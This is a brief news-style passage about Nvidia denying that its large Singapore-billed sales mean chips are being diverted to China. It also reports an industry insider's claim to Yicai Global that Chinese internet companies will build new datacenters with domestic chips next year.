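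Nvidia has denied that its large sales through Singapore show that chips are being diverted to China, on the grounds that a Singapore billing address does not mean the chips stay in Singapore. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies will build new datacenters at home with domestic chips next year, even if that is slower and less profitable, because none of them wants to risk falling behind.
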